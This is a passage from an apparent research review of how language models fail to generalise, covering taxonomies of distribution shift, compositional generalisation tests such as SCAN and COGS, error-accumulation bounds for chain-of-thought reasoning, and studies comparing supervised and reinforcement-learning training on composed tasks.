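An experiment with the chest-pain message would have a practical motivation and test generalisation across domains. The correct answers stay the same, so this is a covariate shift. Its source is natural if real patients wrote the messages, and generated if a program rewrote them. The last axis depends on whether one compares the messages with the fine-tuning or the pretraining data. If nobody has compared them with either, the shift type becomes "assumed shift", a category that grew over the years the review covers.

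GenBench puts spurious features on its axis for the type of generalisation, as part of robustness, and adversarial data on its axis for the source of the shift. One advantage is that the same experiment can be classified on both axes. The boundaries between categories within an axis are less clear, and the paper concedes that "domain" has no precise definition.

A review of 619 experiments found that researchers mostly tested compositional generalisation on fully generated data, while tests of generalisation across tasks and domains most often used natural data. A model that seems worse at combining skills than at handling a new domain may therefore just be worse at tasks that use generated data. Very few studies had compared results on the two kinds of data.

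GenBench helps in choosing a remedy mainly by identifying the statistical type of the shift. For example, "it doesn't run" is a complaint in a software review but praise in a mascara review. This is concept shift, though GenBench calls it label shift, and adding the product category to the input removes the conflict. However, GenBench is a tool for describing research and provides little basis for predicting how a given model will fail.

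A scheme can also start from the literature instead of from definitions. In *LLLMs*, Kostikova, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 14,648 papers from 2022 to early 2025 on the limitations of large language models and grouped them by topic with two clustering methods. Reasoning was the most studied limitation, followed by generalisation. The groups reflect what researchers write about but do not separate causes, so a paper on the chest-pain example might belong under either reasoning or generalisation. One clustering method gives each paper a single label and the other allows several, so choosing a method also means deciding whether categories can overlap.

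### Separating the data from the model

The same difference between two data sets can harm one model but not another. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Natural Language Processing*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2023) therefore separate data variance, which is independent of the model, from shortcut features, which depend on what the model has learned. A classifier that labels "I like this movie" as positive because of the word "movie" instead of "like" relies on a shortcut, even if no shift has yet exposed the problem.

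The patient's hedged style is a case of data variance. If the model has learned that "maybe" indicates a harmless complaint, the same error is also a case of shortcut features. The distinction affects the remedy. Adding more hedged messages to the fine-tuning data should help with an unfamiliar style, but it could strengthen the shortcut if most of the new messages also describe harmless complaints. Correcting the shortcut would also require messages with the same style but different correct answers. Yang and colleagues discuss such remedies, but sort them by technique, such as data augmentation or changes to the model, and not by whether the problem lies in the data or the features.

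The data category is very broad, covering changes of domain, new combinations of familiar elements, and human-written adversarial data. Including some adversarial data is reasonable, because a person can write small variations of test items without using a model. But an input kept because a particular model fails on it doesn't fit a category that is supposed to be model-independent.

In *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, Song, Han and Goodman (2026) sort the failures themselves into three types. Fundamental failures come from the architecture or training of language models and appear across many tasks. Application-specific limitations appear in a particular field. Robustness issues are inconsistent answers to slightly different versions of a problem. They also classify the failures by the type of reasoning involved, which can be informal (everyday judgement), formal (logic, mathematics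 and code) or embodied (about the physical world).

The chest-pain example could receive all three failure labels. Giving different answers when a question is reworded indicates a robustness issue. Song and colleagues list such framing effects among the cognitive biases of language models, which they regard as fundamental. If the problem arises mainly with medical questions, it is also an application-specific limitation. The three labels refer to the cause of a failure, the field in which it occurs and how it appears, so one failure can fit several labels, and Song and colleagues often assign two.

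A failure labelled "fundamental" should recur in other tasks, but this is a rough prediction, and researchers can make a more precise one when they also know the mechanism. For example, many language models that have learned "A is B" cannot infer "B is A", a failure known as the reversal curse. Researchers have attributed it to next-token prediction, which runs in only one direction. This explanation fits a finding that BERT, which reads text in both directions, does not have the problem. It also suggests adding reversed statements to the training data, which several groups have tried. Both the prediction and the remedy come from the explanation, and the label "fundamental" adds little to them.

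For application-specific limitations, Song and colleagues recommend field-specific tools, such as physics simulators for tasks about the physical world. For robustness issues, they recommend testing models on many small variations of a problem. Such testing finds more cases of the failure but does not by itself fix them.

### The four-way division

The division into compositional failure, domain shift, reliance on spurious features and adversarial brittleness combines distinctions from these schemes.

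A compositional failure is failure on a task whose component steps or operations, called atomic skills, the model performs reliably one at a time. Song and colleagues use nearly the same definition. The failure rate must also be higher than the steps' small error rates would produce when combined. Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, define compositional novelty by the training data instead: the data contain the single steps, but neither the complete chain of steps nor direct examples of the whole task. A controlled experiment can meet both definitions. If a model's training data are undisclosed, outsiders can check only whether it performs the steps. Even this check depends on how the task is divided, and Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026), in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*,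 point out that most tasks allow an exponential number of decompositions.

Domain shift is a change in the source, subject, style or format of the inputs while the task stays the same. The failure is the increase in errors that this change causes. "Domain" has no precise definition, so a claim of domain shift is clear only if it specifies which property changed and which data set the inputs are being compared with.

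A spurious feature predicts the answer in the training data but not in the task in general. A model that relies on one can do well until the link between feature and answer weakens or reverses. Adversarial brittleness is failure on inputs that a person or an algorithm found by searching for ones that make the model fail without changing the correct answer.

| Kind of failure | What differs from training | What stays fixed | Who or what selects the failing input | What would show that a failure is not of this kind |
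|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compositional failure | The combination, order or number of steps | The atomic skills, which the model performs reliably one at a time | A test designer who holds out combinations, or a user who happens to need one | The model also fails one of the steps on its own |
| Failure under domain shift | The source, subject, style or format of the inputs | The task and the correct answer to each input | Usually the circumstances of use, such as a new group of users | The model fails as often on equally difficult inputs from the training domain |
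| Reliance on a spurious feature | How often the feature occurs with each answer | The features that determine the correct answer | A new population in which the link is different, or a researcher who breaks it | Changing only this feature leaves the model's answer the same |
| Adversarial brittleness | A detail of the input that a search has found to cause errors | The correct answer | A person or algorithm that searches for errors | The input came from ordinary use or a random sample, without any search |

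### Four different criteria

Each kind of failure is defined by a different criterion: compositional failures by the structure of the task, failures under domain shift by the source of the data, reliance on a spurious feature by which feature the model uses, and adversarial brittleness by how someone found the input. The other columns of the table describe what is typical. For example, domain shift usually comes from new users, but an attacker can also cause it by deliberately choosing an unfamiliar style.

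The chest-pain message can meet any of the four criteria. Suppose the patient also asks about a medicine, so the model must work out what her symptoms suggest and then whether the medicine is safe for someone with that condition. If it performs each step reliably but gives the wrong final answer, the failure is compositional. If the hedged style causes errors that clinical prose does not, the model has failed under domain shift. If the model treats "maybe" as a sign of a harmless complaint, it is relying on a spurious feature. If a tester tried a thousand wordings and kept this one because the model failed on it, the failure is an example of adversarial brittleness. The four kinds are distinct, but the same message can fit several of them.

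The adversarial criterion can classify identical failures differently. If a patient happens to type the exact sentence that a tester found, the model gives the same wrong answer for the same internal reasons, but only the tester's case counts as adversarial. The distinction is still useful because a tester who finds one failure after a thousand attempts has learned only that the failure exists. Estimating how often it occurs in practice requires a random sample of patients' messages.

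The division is not exhaustive either, because it omits errors from concept shift, such as recommending a drug that a medical authority withdrew after the model's training ended. It also omits errors a model may make because it never learned a rare fact, even when the question is otherwise typical of its training data.

The four labels support different predictions. A model that fails compositionally should also have trouble with other new combinations of the same skills, and one that fails under domain shift should have trouble with other inputs from the same source. A model that relies on a spurious feature should make errors wherever that feature conflicts with the correct answer, including in familiar domains. After an adversarial failure, a further search will probably find more such inputs, but how often they occur in ordinary use remains unknown.

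Failures with different labels may also need different remedies, such as practice in combining steps, data from the new source, examples that break the spurious link, or training on the inputs that the search found. Jiang and Teney's experiments support choosing a remedy by label for covariate shift, label shift and spurious correlation, but they did not include compositional or adversarial failures. When a failure has more than one label, a single remedy may fix only part of it. For example, a model trained on enough hedged messages to understand them may still answer wrongly when it has to combine two steps.

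## Failure to combine known skills in theory and in controlled tests

A task is compositional if the correct answer to a complex input depends only on the input's parts and how they fit together. Someone who knows what "jump" and "twice" mean can follow the instruction "jump twice" the first time they hear it. Systematicity is this ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. Productivity is the ability to handle combinations longer or more deeply nested than any encountered before. A model may have one ability without the other, so experiments usually test them separately.

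### Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument

The debate about whether neural networks have these abilities began as a debate about the human mind. In 1988, the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued against connectionism, the view that the mind is a neural network. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Thought is systematic. People who can understand "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John".
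2. This holds for all normal minds and is no coincidence, so a theory of the mind's architecture has to explain it.
3. A classical architecture, which applies rules to symbols according to their arrangement, does explain it. Both sentences consist of the same symbols in different positions, and the same rules process both.
4. The architecture of a neural network does not explain it. One can build a network that handles both sentences, but one can just as easily build a network that handles only the first.
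5. So a neural network is not an adequate theory of the mind's architecture, unless it merely implements a classical system.

They gave a parallel argument from productivity, but unlike the argument from systematicity, it assumes that people could in principle think infinitely many thoughts.

One connectionist reply, from Paul Smolensky, rejects the assumption that only classical symbols can have structure. A network can represent "John loves the girl" by the sum

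lover ⊗ John + loved ⊗ girl,

where each word stands for a vector and ⊗ multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the other. Exchanging John and the girl gives the other sentence. If the vectors for "lover" and "loved" have length one and are at right angles, multiplying the sum by "lover" returns John. The network therefore has recoverable parts, although it stores no separate symbols. Fodor objected that nothing forces a network to use these parts when it computes.

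Another reply accepts premise 4 but denies that it matters much, because training might produce systematicity even if the architecture does not guarantee it. Experiments can test this claim, though they cannot settle what a theory of the mind has to explain. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) describes the evidence from the following decades as inconclusive. For example, a 1998 study found that networks did not always generalise to new pairs of familiar items, while later studies found systematic behaviour in networks that modelled language.

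### SCAN, COGS and the reply from meta-learning

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, studied the question in modern networks using SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands in simplified English. The network has to translate each command into a sequence of actions. "Jump around right" means turning right and then jumping, and doing this four times. SCAN uses only 13 words and 6 actions. Lake and Baroni trained and tested recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, on three different splits of the commands.

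In the first test, they divided the commands at random and used 80% for training. The best network translated 99.8% of the remaining commands correctly. When they used only 4% for training, accuracy was still about 93%. None of the test commands appeared in the training set, but their parts appeared there in many similar commands.

The second test measured productivity. The training commands required at most 22 actions and the test commands between 24 and 48. The best network got 20.8% right. Stopping too early did not explain all of its errors, because accuracy rose only to 60.2% when Lake and Baroni supplied the correct length. The networks could produce long sequences, since they handled nearly all of those in the random division.

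The third test measured systematicity. The training data contained "jump" only as a command by itself, along with many combinations of the other verbs, such as "walk twice". The test commands combined "jump" with other words, and the best network got only about 1% of them right. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) attributes this failure to real regularities in the training data. In that data, "jump" never occurs next to another word, so a network can treat it as a special case without making any training errors. The paper's own network, which processes word order and word meaning separately, did substantially better than other recurrent networks.

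The "jump" test may be unfair. *Jump to better conclusions* argues that SCAN does not necessarily test for strong generalisation. *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018), a follow-up by Loula and colleagues, therefore tested new arrangements, such as "jump around right", of words that had all already appeared in combinations. According to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), they found considerably more systematic generalisation but still concluded that the networks did not learn compositionally. The same paper adds that convolutional networks later did better on SCAN than recurrent ones, but their errors followed no rule.

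COGS, which Kim and Linzen published in 2020, moved the test closer to ordinary language. The network translates English sentences into logical formulas that state who did what to whom. Some nouns occur in the training data only as subjects and in the test only as objects, and other test sentences are more deeply nested than any in training. Transformers and LSTMs scored 96–99% on ordinary held-out sentences but 16–35% on the new combinations. Their accuracy was close to zero on new sentence structures.

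In 2023, Lake and Baroni replied to the argument from systematicity in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*. They trained a transformer on a long series of small tasks, each with its own invented language. In each task, the network saw a few examples of nonsense words with their meanings and had to interpret new combinations of those words. The meanings changed from task to task, so the network had to work them out from the examples instead of memorising them. This kind of training is called meta-learning, or learning how to learn. On a test of this type, people were right about 80% of the time, and the network did about as well and made similar mistakes.

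When Lake and Baroni applied the method to SCAN and COGS, errors fell below 1% on the "jump" test and on familiar words in new roles, but the network still failed completely on SCAN's longer sequences and COGS's new structures. The experiment shows that a standard network can become systematic with suitable training. This supports the reply that training can supply what the architecture does not guarantee, but only for systematicity and not for productivity.

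### How errors accumulate

A low score on a long task does not by itself show that a model cannot combine its skills. If a model performs each step correctly with probability p, errors at different steps are independent, and any error spoils the final answer, then the model completes all T steps correctly with probability pᵀ. With p = 0.99 and T = 50, this is about 60.5%.

| Accuracy per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
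|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99.0% | 95.1% | 90.5% |
| 99% | 90.4% | 60.5% | 36.6% |
| 95% | 59.9% | 7.7% | 0.6% |

A model with 99% accuracy per step should be expected to fail about 40% of 50-step tasks. The remedy is to make the steps more reliable. The model has a compositional failure only if it fails more often than this.

Errors are often not independent, however. If they all fall on the same 1% of problems, the model completes 99% of the 50-step tasks. If no two errors fall on the same problem, it completes only 1 − 50 × 0.01 = 50%. Single-step errors alone could therefore explain a score of 55% but not one of 30%, provided the steps are as accurate within the chain as in isolation. A model that notices and corrects its own errors can also do better than pᵀ.

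### A bound on the error of a composed task

Liang and colleagues develop the same reasoning into a bound for language models that write a chain of thought. Let f be a model that reads the current state of a problem and writes the next k tokens, and let F be the procedure of applying f repeatedly, T times, to its own output. Let Q be the distribution of starting inputs and final answers for the whole task. Let Qᵢ be the distribution of the correct state before step i, together with the correct output of that step. The bound is then

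R(F, Q) ≤ (kB / log 2) × [R(f, Q₁) + … + R(f, Q_T)].

As before, R is the expected loss. The loss on a token is −log of the probability the model gives to the correct token, capped at B, and the loss on a step is the average over its k tokens.

The proof is based on the first step, i, at which the model writes a wrong token. The model's state is correct until then, so its input at that step comes from Qᵢ. The model always writes its most probable token, so when that token is wrong, the correct one has a probability of at most ½ and a loss of at least log 2. Averaged over the step's k tokens, the loss is at least (log 2)/k. The chance of an error at step i is therefore at most k/log 2 times R(f, Qᵢ). After an error, the final loss can be as high as B, which is why B appears in the formula.

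The constant in front of the sum does not depend on the number of steps, T, but the sum usually grows with it. Liang and colleagues show that this growth is unavoidable in general. In their example, one wrong token stays in the state and makes everything after it wrong, so the final answer is wrong with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵀ, where p is now the error rate per step. This probability is at least Tp/2 when Tp ≤ 1.

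The bound can also be very loose. The final loss can never exceed B, so the bound is uninformative once the step risks add up to (log 2)/k. With ten tokens per step, this limit is about 0.07, and a 50-step task reaches it with an average loss of 0.0014 per step.

In practice, the risk of each step has to be estimated from data. With n training examples per step, analysing each of the T steps separately would give an estimation error proportional to T/√n. Because the same model performs every step, Liang and colleagues can pool the examples, which makes the error proportional to √(T/n). For a fixed n, four times as many steps then double the estimation error instead of quadrupling it.

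So far the bound assumes that the training examples for each step come from Qᵢ. In that case only the combination is new. If they come from another distribution, Pᵢ, each step adds an extra term:

R(F, Q) ≤ (kB / log 2) × [sum over all steps of R(f, Pᵢ) + dᵢ].

Here dᵢ is the largest difference between R(g, Qᵢ) and R(g, Pᵢ) across all models g that the network could represent. Suppose one operation doubles every letter in a string. Applying it three times makes the string eight times as long, so the next step may receive a longer input than any in the training data. The model may fail at that step even though it performs the same operation perfectly on short strings. The extra term accounts for such failures, which are due to an unfamiliar step and not to the combination alone. But because dᵢ is a maximum over all these models, a large value does not mean that the trained model will fail.

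The bound applies only if the written state contains all the information needed for the next step. It also assumes that the correct intermediate steps are available for training, and Liang and colleagues exclude reinforcement learning and methods that search among several chains. Because it is an upper bound, it can show that composition will succeed when the steps are reliable and familiar, but not that a model will fail when they are not.

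### Chain-of-thought reasoning as a "mirage"

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, reached a pessimistic conclusion about composition. They trained transformers of 62,000 to 3 billion parameters from scratch to transform short strings of letters. One operation, "rotate", replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, and the other, "shift", moves the first letter to the end. To rotate and then shift APPL, the model writes NCCY, then a note that the shift remains, then the answer, CCYN.

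The models were always right on pairs of operations they had seen in training. In the main test of composition, they were trained on rotate–rotate, rotate–shift and shift–rotate, then tested on shift–shift. Only 0.01% of the final answers were correct, although the intermediate string was right every time. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the models copying the most similar pattern from training. A rotation always followed an initial shift in the training data, so a model could learn to rotate after an initial shift regardless of the instruction.

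The few correct answers fit this explanation. For a string such as ANAN, rotating and shifting give the same result, NANA. Only 26 of the 456,976 possible four-letter strings have this property, or about 0.006%, which rounds to the reported 0.01%. In another experiment, models trained only on rotate–shift got the right answer to every shift–rotate problem but the wrong intermediate string, because they applied the operations in the order they were trained on, and the order doesn't affect the result. When Zhao and colleagues replaced rotation with reversal of the string, which makes the order matter, these correct answers disappeared.

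They also varied the length of the strings. Models trained on four-letter strings got no answers right for strings of three or five letters, and often still produced four letters. Changes of format also reduced accuracy. With random insertions, deletions and replacements at a noise level of 5%, it fell from 100% to 32.3% for LLaMA3-8B and to 10.0% for Qwen3-14B, both pretrained models that the researchers had fine-tuned on the task. Some of this loss may not be a failure of the model, since nobody can recover a letter that a noise symbol has replaced, and errors caused by noise are not compositional in any case.

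Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning is a "brittle mirage" outside the training distribution. They support this with a bound in which the test risk is at most the average training loss plus a sampling term and 2BΔ, where B is the maximum loss and Δ measures the distance between the training and test distributions on a scale from 0 to 1. If none of the test inputs could occur in training, for example because the training data exclude a certain pair of operations, Δ is 1 and the bound exceeds B. The bound then doesn't show whether the model succeeds or fails, so the evidence for the conclusion has to come from the experiments.

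The failures may also not all be compositional in the sense used here, which requires that the model can perform each step by itself. Pretrained models fine-tuned only on two-step problems scored 0% on one-step problems. They had learned a two-step routine but had not learned, or no longer used, the separate operations. Zhao and colleagues do not report accuracy on single operations for the main test, although the correct intermediate strings show that the models could perform the first step within a chain.

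### Longer chains from short ones

Liang and colleagues obtained much better results on a similar task. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small pretrained model, to apply five operations to strings of Greek letters: reversing the string, swapping certain letters, doubling each letter, removing repetitions and moving the first letter to the end. At each step the model wrote the current string and the remaining operations. The training sets contained about the same total number of steps, so those with longer chains had fewer chains.

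| Training data | 3 steps | 5 steps | 7 steps | 9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single steps | 91.8% | 63.1% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| Three-step chains | 99.3% | 95.7% | 88.9% | 79.3% |
| Three- and five-step chains | 100.0% | 97.9% | 94.0% | 90.4% |
| Three-step chains, final answers only | 75.9% | 30.2% | 11.0% | 5.1% |

The model trained only on single steps still solved most three-step problems. Training on short chains of steps gave good results on chains up to three times as long, but only if the model wrote out the intermediate steps.

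These results also contain compositional failures. For the model trained on single steps, an accuracy of 91.8% on three-step problems corresponds to about 97.2% per step. If the steps were independent and equally accurate, the model should solve 77% of the nine-step problems, but it solved 22%. The same calculation for the model trained on three-step chains predicts 98% on nine steps, but it solved 79%. A likely reason is that the nine-step problems contain unfamiliar steps, since each problem begins with a list of nine operations and repeated doubling can make the strings very long. If so, the extra term in the bound accounts for the shortfall.

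In a test similar to SCAN's "jump" test, Liang and colleagues removed one operation from all the training chains and kept it only in single-step examples. Accuracy on nine-step problems ranged from 66.7% to 87.1%, depending on the operation removed. If the test chose operations uniformly, only about 13% of those problems would lack the removed operation, so the model must often have combined it with others. When the removed operation was reversal, accuracy fell from 87.1% to 5.5% without a chain of thought.

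They then omitted the remaining operations and the input string from each written step. Average accuracy fell from 96.9% to 95.6% on three-step problems, but from 85.4% to 67.6% on seven-step problems. Writing out the full state therefore helps, especially in long chains, as expected from the theory.

Liang and colleagues also fine-tuned two models on 30,000 worked solutions to mathematics problems and tested them on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. Llama2-7B scored 39.1% when trained with intermediate steps and 8.2% when trained only on final answers. This result is weaker evidence about composition because the training and test problems belong to the same family.

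### Why the two studies disagree

Writing out the state does not by itself explain the difference, because Zhao and colleagues' models also wrote the intermediate string and the remaining operation, and still failed. Writing the state lets a model treat each step separately, but a transformer can still read the original instruction and everything else in its context, so it can also learn a rule for the whole sequence.

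Pretraining alone does not explain the difference either. On new combinations, the fine-tuned LLaMA3-8B reached only 8.5% and Qwen3-14B 0.01%, although both are larger than the model in Liang and colleagues' experiments.

The variety of the training combinations may better explain the difference. Two operations form only four possible pairs, and Zhao and colleagues trained on at most three of them, so a model can memorise what to do for each pair. Five operations allow 125 different three-step chains, and Liang and colleagues' training set contained 1,666 examples of such chains. With that many chains, learning the five operations separately is much easier than learning every sequence. Even their single-step data, which contained no combinations, taught each operation by itself.

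The amount of fine-tuning also differed greatly. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned their pretrained models for 24,000 updates with 128 examples each, or about 3 million examples including repetitions. Liang and colleagues' single-step training used 5,000 examples three times each, or 15,000 in total. Long training on a few fixed patterns may have suppressed more general abilities the pretrained models already had.

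Neither study varied these factors one at a time, so how much each contributes is uncertain. One of Zhao and colleagues' results suggests that their models were close to being able to compose. When they added examples of the missing combination, amounting to about 0.015% of the data, the models quickly learned it. Zhao and colleagues regard this as a patch that slightly enlarges the training distribution. But so few examples probably couldn't teach an operation from scratch, so the models may have reused what they had learned from other combinations.

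In *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation that fits both studies. They distinguish skills, such as reversing a string, from routing, which determines what each skill receives as input. If the training data show only one standard solution per problem, the same skills and routing nearly always occur together, and supervised fine-tuning provides no training signal for separating them. Zhao and colleagues' data are an extreme case of this.

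According to Kong and colleagues, reinforcement learning can separate them because the model generates different solutions. Suppose 10% of its attempts include a certain step, and these succeed 60% of the time, compared with 20% for the others. Then 24% of all attempts succeed, and a quarter of the successful ones include the step. Training on these successes makes the step more common. If the model never uses the step, however, reinforcement learning can't reward it, so supervised training has to provide the skills first.

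In controlled tests with string transformations, Kong and colleagues found that models generalised better after training on chains than after training on isolated steps, which agrees with the table above. When they withheld a skill from the reinforcement learning, adding isolated examples of it did not repair the resulting weakness, but adding chains that used it did. This seems to conflict with Liang and colleagues' finding that a model could use an operation in chains after seeing it only in single steps. But Liang and colleagues trained their model differently, using only supervised fine-tuning and mixing the single steps with chains of the other operations in one training set.

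## Failure to combine known skills in language and reasoning models

A model may correctly name a film's director and that director's birthplace when asked separately, yet give a wrong answer to "Where was the film's director born?" In *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models*, Press and colleagues (2023) measured such failures with the compositionality gap, the share of two-step questions a model gets wrong among those whose individual steps it answers correctly. Dziri and colleagues (2023), in *Faith and Fate*, examined longer tasks, such as multiplication and logic puzzles. They represented each calculation as a graph of its steps and found that accuracy can fall as the graph becomes more complex. They suggested that models match solution patterns from training instead of learning a systematic procedure.

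Both studies predate reasoning models, and current models solve many problems that take several steps. For example, in *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026) measured 89.5% accuracy for Claude Opus 5 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. This score does not show that the gap has closed, because GPQA-Diamond does not test the steps of each question separately, and contamination may have raised the result.

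Newer models have mixed results on SCAN and COGS. Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, applied supervised fine-tuning to two small pretrained models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Both then scored 81–82% on COGS, where earlier transformers and LSTMs had scored 16–35% on new combinations. On SCAN's longer sequences, the two models scored 12% and 18%, below the 20.8% of Lake and Baroni's best recurrent network. Pretraining therefore seems to help more with new combinations of familiar parts than with longer ones. Most recent experiments vary the length or depth of a task.

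### Puzzles of increasing size

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) tested reasoning models on four puzzles. Each puzzle keeps the same rules at every size, so a larger version mainly requires more steps of the same kind.

| Puzzle | Task | Fewest moves |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move n disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one | 2ⁿ − 1 |
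| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers in a row that has one empty space | (n + 1)² − 1 |
| River Crossing | Take n actors and their n agents across a river in a small boat, without leaving an actor with another agent unless the actor's own agent is there | 11 for n = 3 |
| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of blocks by moving only the top blocks | Depends on the arrangement |

The researchers compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its long chain of thought, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, its conventional counterpart. They allowed up to 64,000 tokens per attempt and analysed 25 attempts at each puzzle size. On small puzzles, the conventional versions did as well as the reasoning versions or better. The reasoning versions did better on medium-sized puzzles, and both scored zero on large ones. The scores of other reasoning models, including o3-mini, also fell to zero on large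 puzzles. As the puzzles approached the size at which the reasoning models failed, the models began to write shorter chains of thought, although they usually had plenty of tokens left. Supplying the solution algorithm in the prompt did not help on Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping.

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment largely written by Claude Opus, argued that these results mostly reflect the experiment's design. Some River Crossing puzzles had no solution, because a three-person boat cannot take six or more pairs across. A model that correctly recognised this still scored zero. The Blocks World prompt asked for the shortest solution, which is much harder to find than a valid one, although the scoring accepted any valid solution.

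Lawsen also points to limits on output. At about ten tokens per move, listing the solution for 12 disks takes about 41,000 tokens, and for 13 disks about 82,000, which exceeds the limit. But most models had already collapsed by nine disks, where the list takes only about 5,000 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges this and suggests that models stop before reaching the limit. In a replication he cites, one model's output included "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here".

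He then asked four models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. They were highly accurate and used fewer than 5,000 tokens, whereas writing out all 32,767 moves would have taken about 330,000. He ran too few trials for a reliable estimate of their accuracy.

In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues removed the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. The models had already mostly failed River Crossing at three pairs. In the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks, which takes 255 moves, the first wrong move typically came at around move 40. An illegal move at that point is an error, regardless of how the model would have handled the length of the full list. The researchers also removed the randomness from DeepSeek-R1's choice of tokens, and its accuracy still collapsed,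 at eight disks instead of nine.

These replies answer the objection about output limits, but the accumulation of small errors could still explain much of the collapse. With its usual randomness, DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles, which take at least 255 moves. If errors were independent, this would correspond to an accuracy of about 99.3% per move. The same accuracy would give a success rate of about 43% for seven disks and 3% for nine. The fall looks sudden partly because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. Removing randomness does not rule out this explanation, because a deterministic model can still make errors.

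Other results fit this explanation less well. If accuracy per move were constant, the first error should come at about the same move however many disks there are. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve, so individual moves seem to have become less reliable in the larger puzzle. In River Crossing with three pairs, it failed after about four moves, which is too early for small errors to have accumulated. The model may have lacked a necessary skill, and Shojaee and colleagues suspect that such puzzles are rare on the web. They did not test single moves on their own, so their results don't show whether the model lacked a skill or failed to combine skills it had. The models date from early 2025, and the puzzle sizes at which they failed are weak evidence of where current models would fail.

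### Training on single skills and on whole tasks

Researchers can separate these explanations by training a model on individual skills and then testing it on tasks that combine them. He, Li and colleagues did this with data structures (ways of organising data in a computer) in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026). They describe each task by a dependency graph. Each node is one use of a skill, and an arrow from one node to another means that the second needs the output of the first.

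For example, a binary search tree stores numbers so that smaller ones lie to the left and larger ones to the right. Building a tree from 1, 2 and 3 takes three insertions. Each insertion needs the tree that the previous one produced, so the graph is a chain of three nodes. He and colleagues distinguish three levels of difficulty:

| Level | Shape of the graph | Example | Added difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
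| One repeated skill | A chain | Insert several numbers in turn | Staying correct over many steps |
| Switching skills | A chain | Insert and delete numbers in random order | Using the output of one skill as the input to another |
| Branching and merging | Branches that join again | Build a segment tree, in which each node combines the results from two smaller parts of a list | Retrieving and combining results from earlier branches |

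The researchers trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small language model, with reinforcement learning. One copy practised single operations, such as inserting one number into a list. Another practised sequences of operations and received a reward only if the final result was correct. Length means the initial size of the data structure for single operations and the number of operations for sequences. Training used lengths of 5 to 10, and the tests went up to 30.

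Training the model on single operations improved its performance on those operations, but the gain on sequences was small when a sequence repeated one skill and close to zero when it mixed insertions and deletions. Two other small models showed the same pattern. Training on sequences improved performance on sequences, and the resulting model did about as well on single operations as the model trained only on those.

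The difference was greatest for segment trees. All versions of the model performed single operations almost perfectly, but the accuracy of the version trained on single operations soon fell to near zero as the trees grew. Building a segment tree from 30 numbers takes 29 merges, so independent errors would reduce the success rate to about 1% only if each merge were about 86% accurate. The models' accuracy on single operations was well above that, so this is good evidence of a compositional failure in the strict sense. Training on whole trees helped a great deal, but accuracy still fell sharply with length.

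The two training methods gave unequal amounts of practice. He and colleagues used the same number of training steps for both, but an example with ten operations gives practice in ten operations instead of one. This could explain part of the difference for the harder skills, but not for segment trees, where there was almost nothing left to learn about single operations.

He and colleagues explain the asymmetry with a bound. Let ε be the error rate on the single-skill training data. For each situation a model might face, divide the expected number of times it occurs in a composed task by its frequency in the single-skill data, and let C be the largest of these ratios. Then

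probability of failing the composed task ≤ C × ε.

Suppose a task has ten steps. On average, five use ordinary lists and five use lists that arise only after a deletion. If the second kind makes up 1% of the single-skill data, C is 5/0.01 = 500. An error rate of 0.1% on those data then allows a failure rate of up to 50%, because the errors may all fall on the rare lists, which gives an error rate of 10% at five of the ten steps. If the single-skill data contained equal numbers of both kinds, C would be 5/0.5 = 10, and the bound would be 1%. In tasks with branches, the model may also have to choose among several operations that are ready at once. Single-skill data never contain this situation, so even perfect accuracy on them puts no limit on the failure rate for such tasks.

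Conversely, if an error at the first step always makes the final answer wrong, a model cannot make first-step errors more often than it fails the whole task. Good performance on composed tasks therefore implies good performance on single skills, at least for inputs like those at the first step.

The kind of training also matters. He and colleagues found that a model trained with SFT on worked solutions to sequences did well at the lengths it had seen but much worse on longer ones, while a model trained with RL declined less. Fu and Liu found a smaller advantage for RL on older tests. Their best version of RL raised Llama's score on SCAN's longer sequences from 12% to 23%, but gains elsewhere were mostly a few percentage points. RL and SFT did about equally well when Fu and Liu sampled many answers per question and counted a success if any was correct. So in these experiments, RL mostly made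 the model more likely to give correct answers it could already produce.

Practice in combining skills does not teach a model the skills it lacks. When He and colleagues added tasks that required new skills, such as working in several dimensions or translating a story into a data structure, training on sequences brought only modest gains.

### Several independent tasks in one prompt

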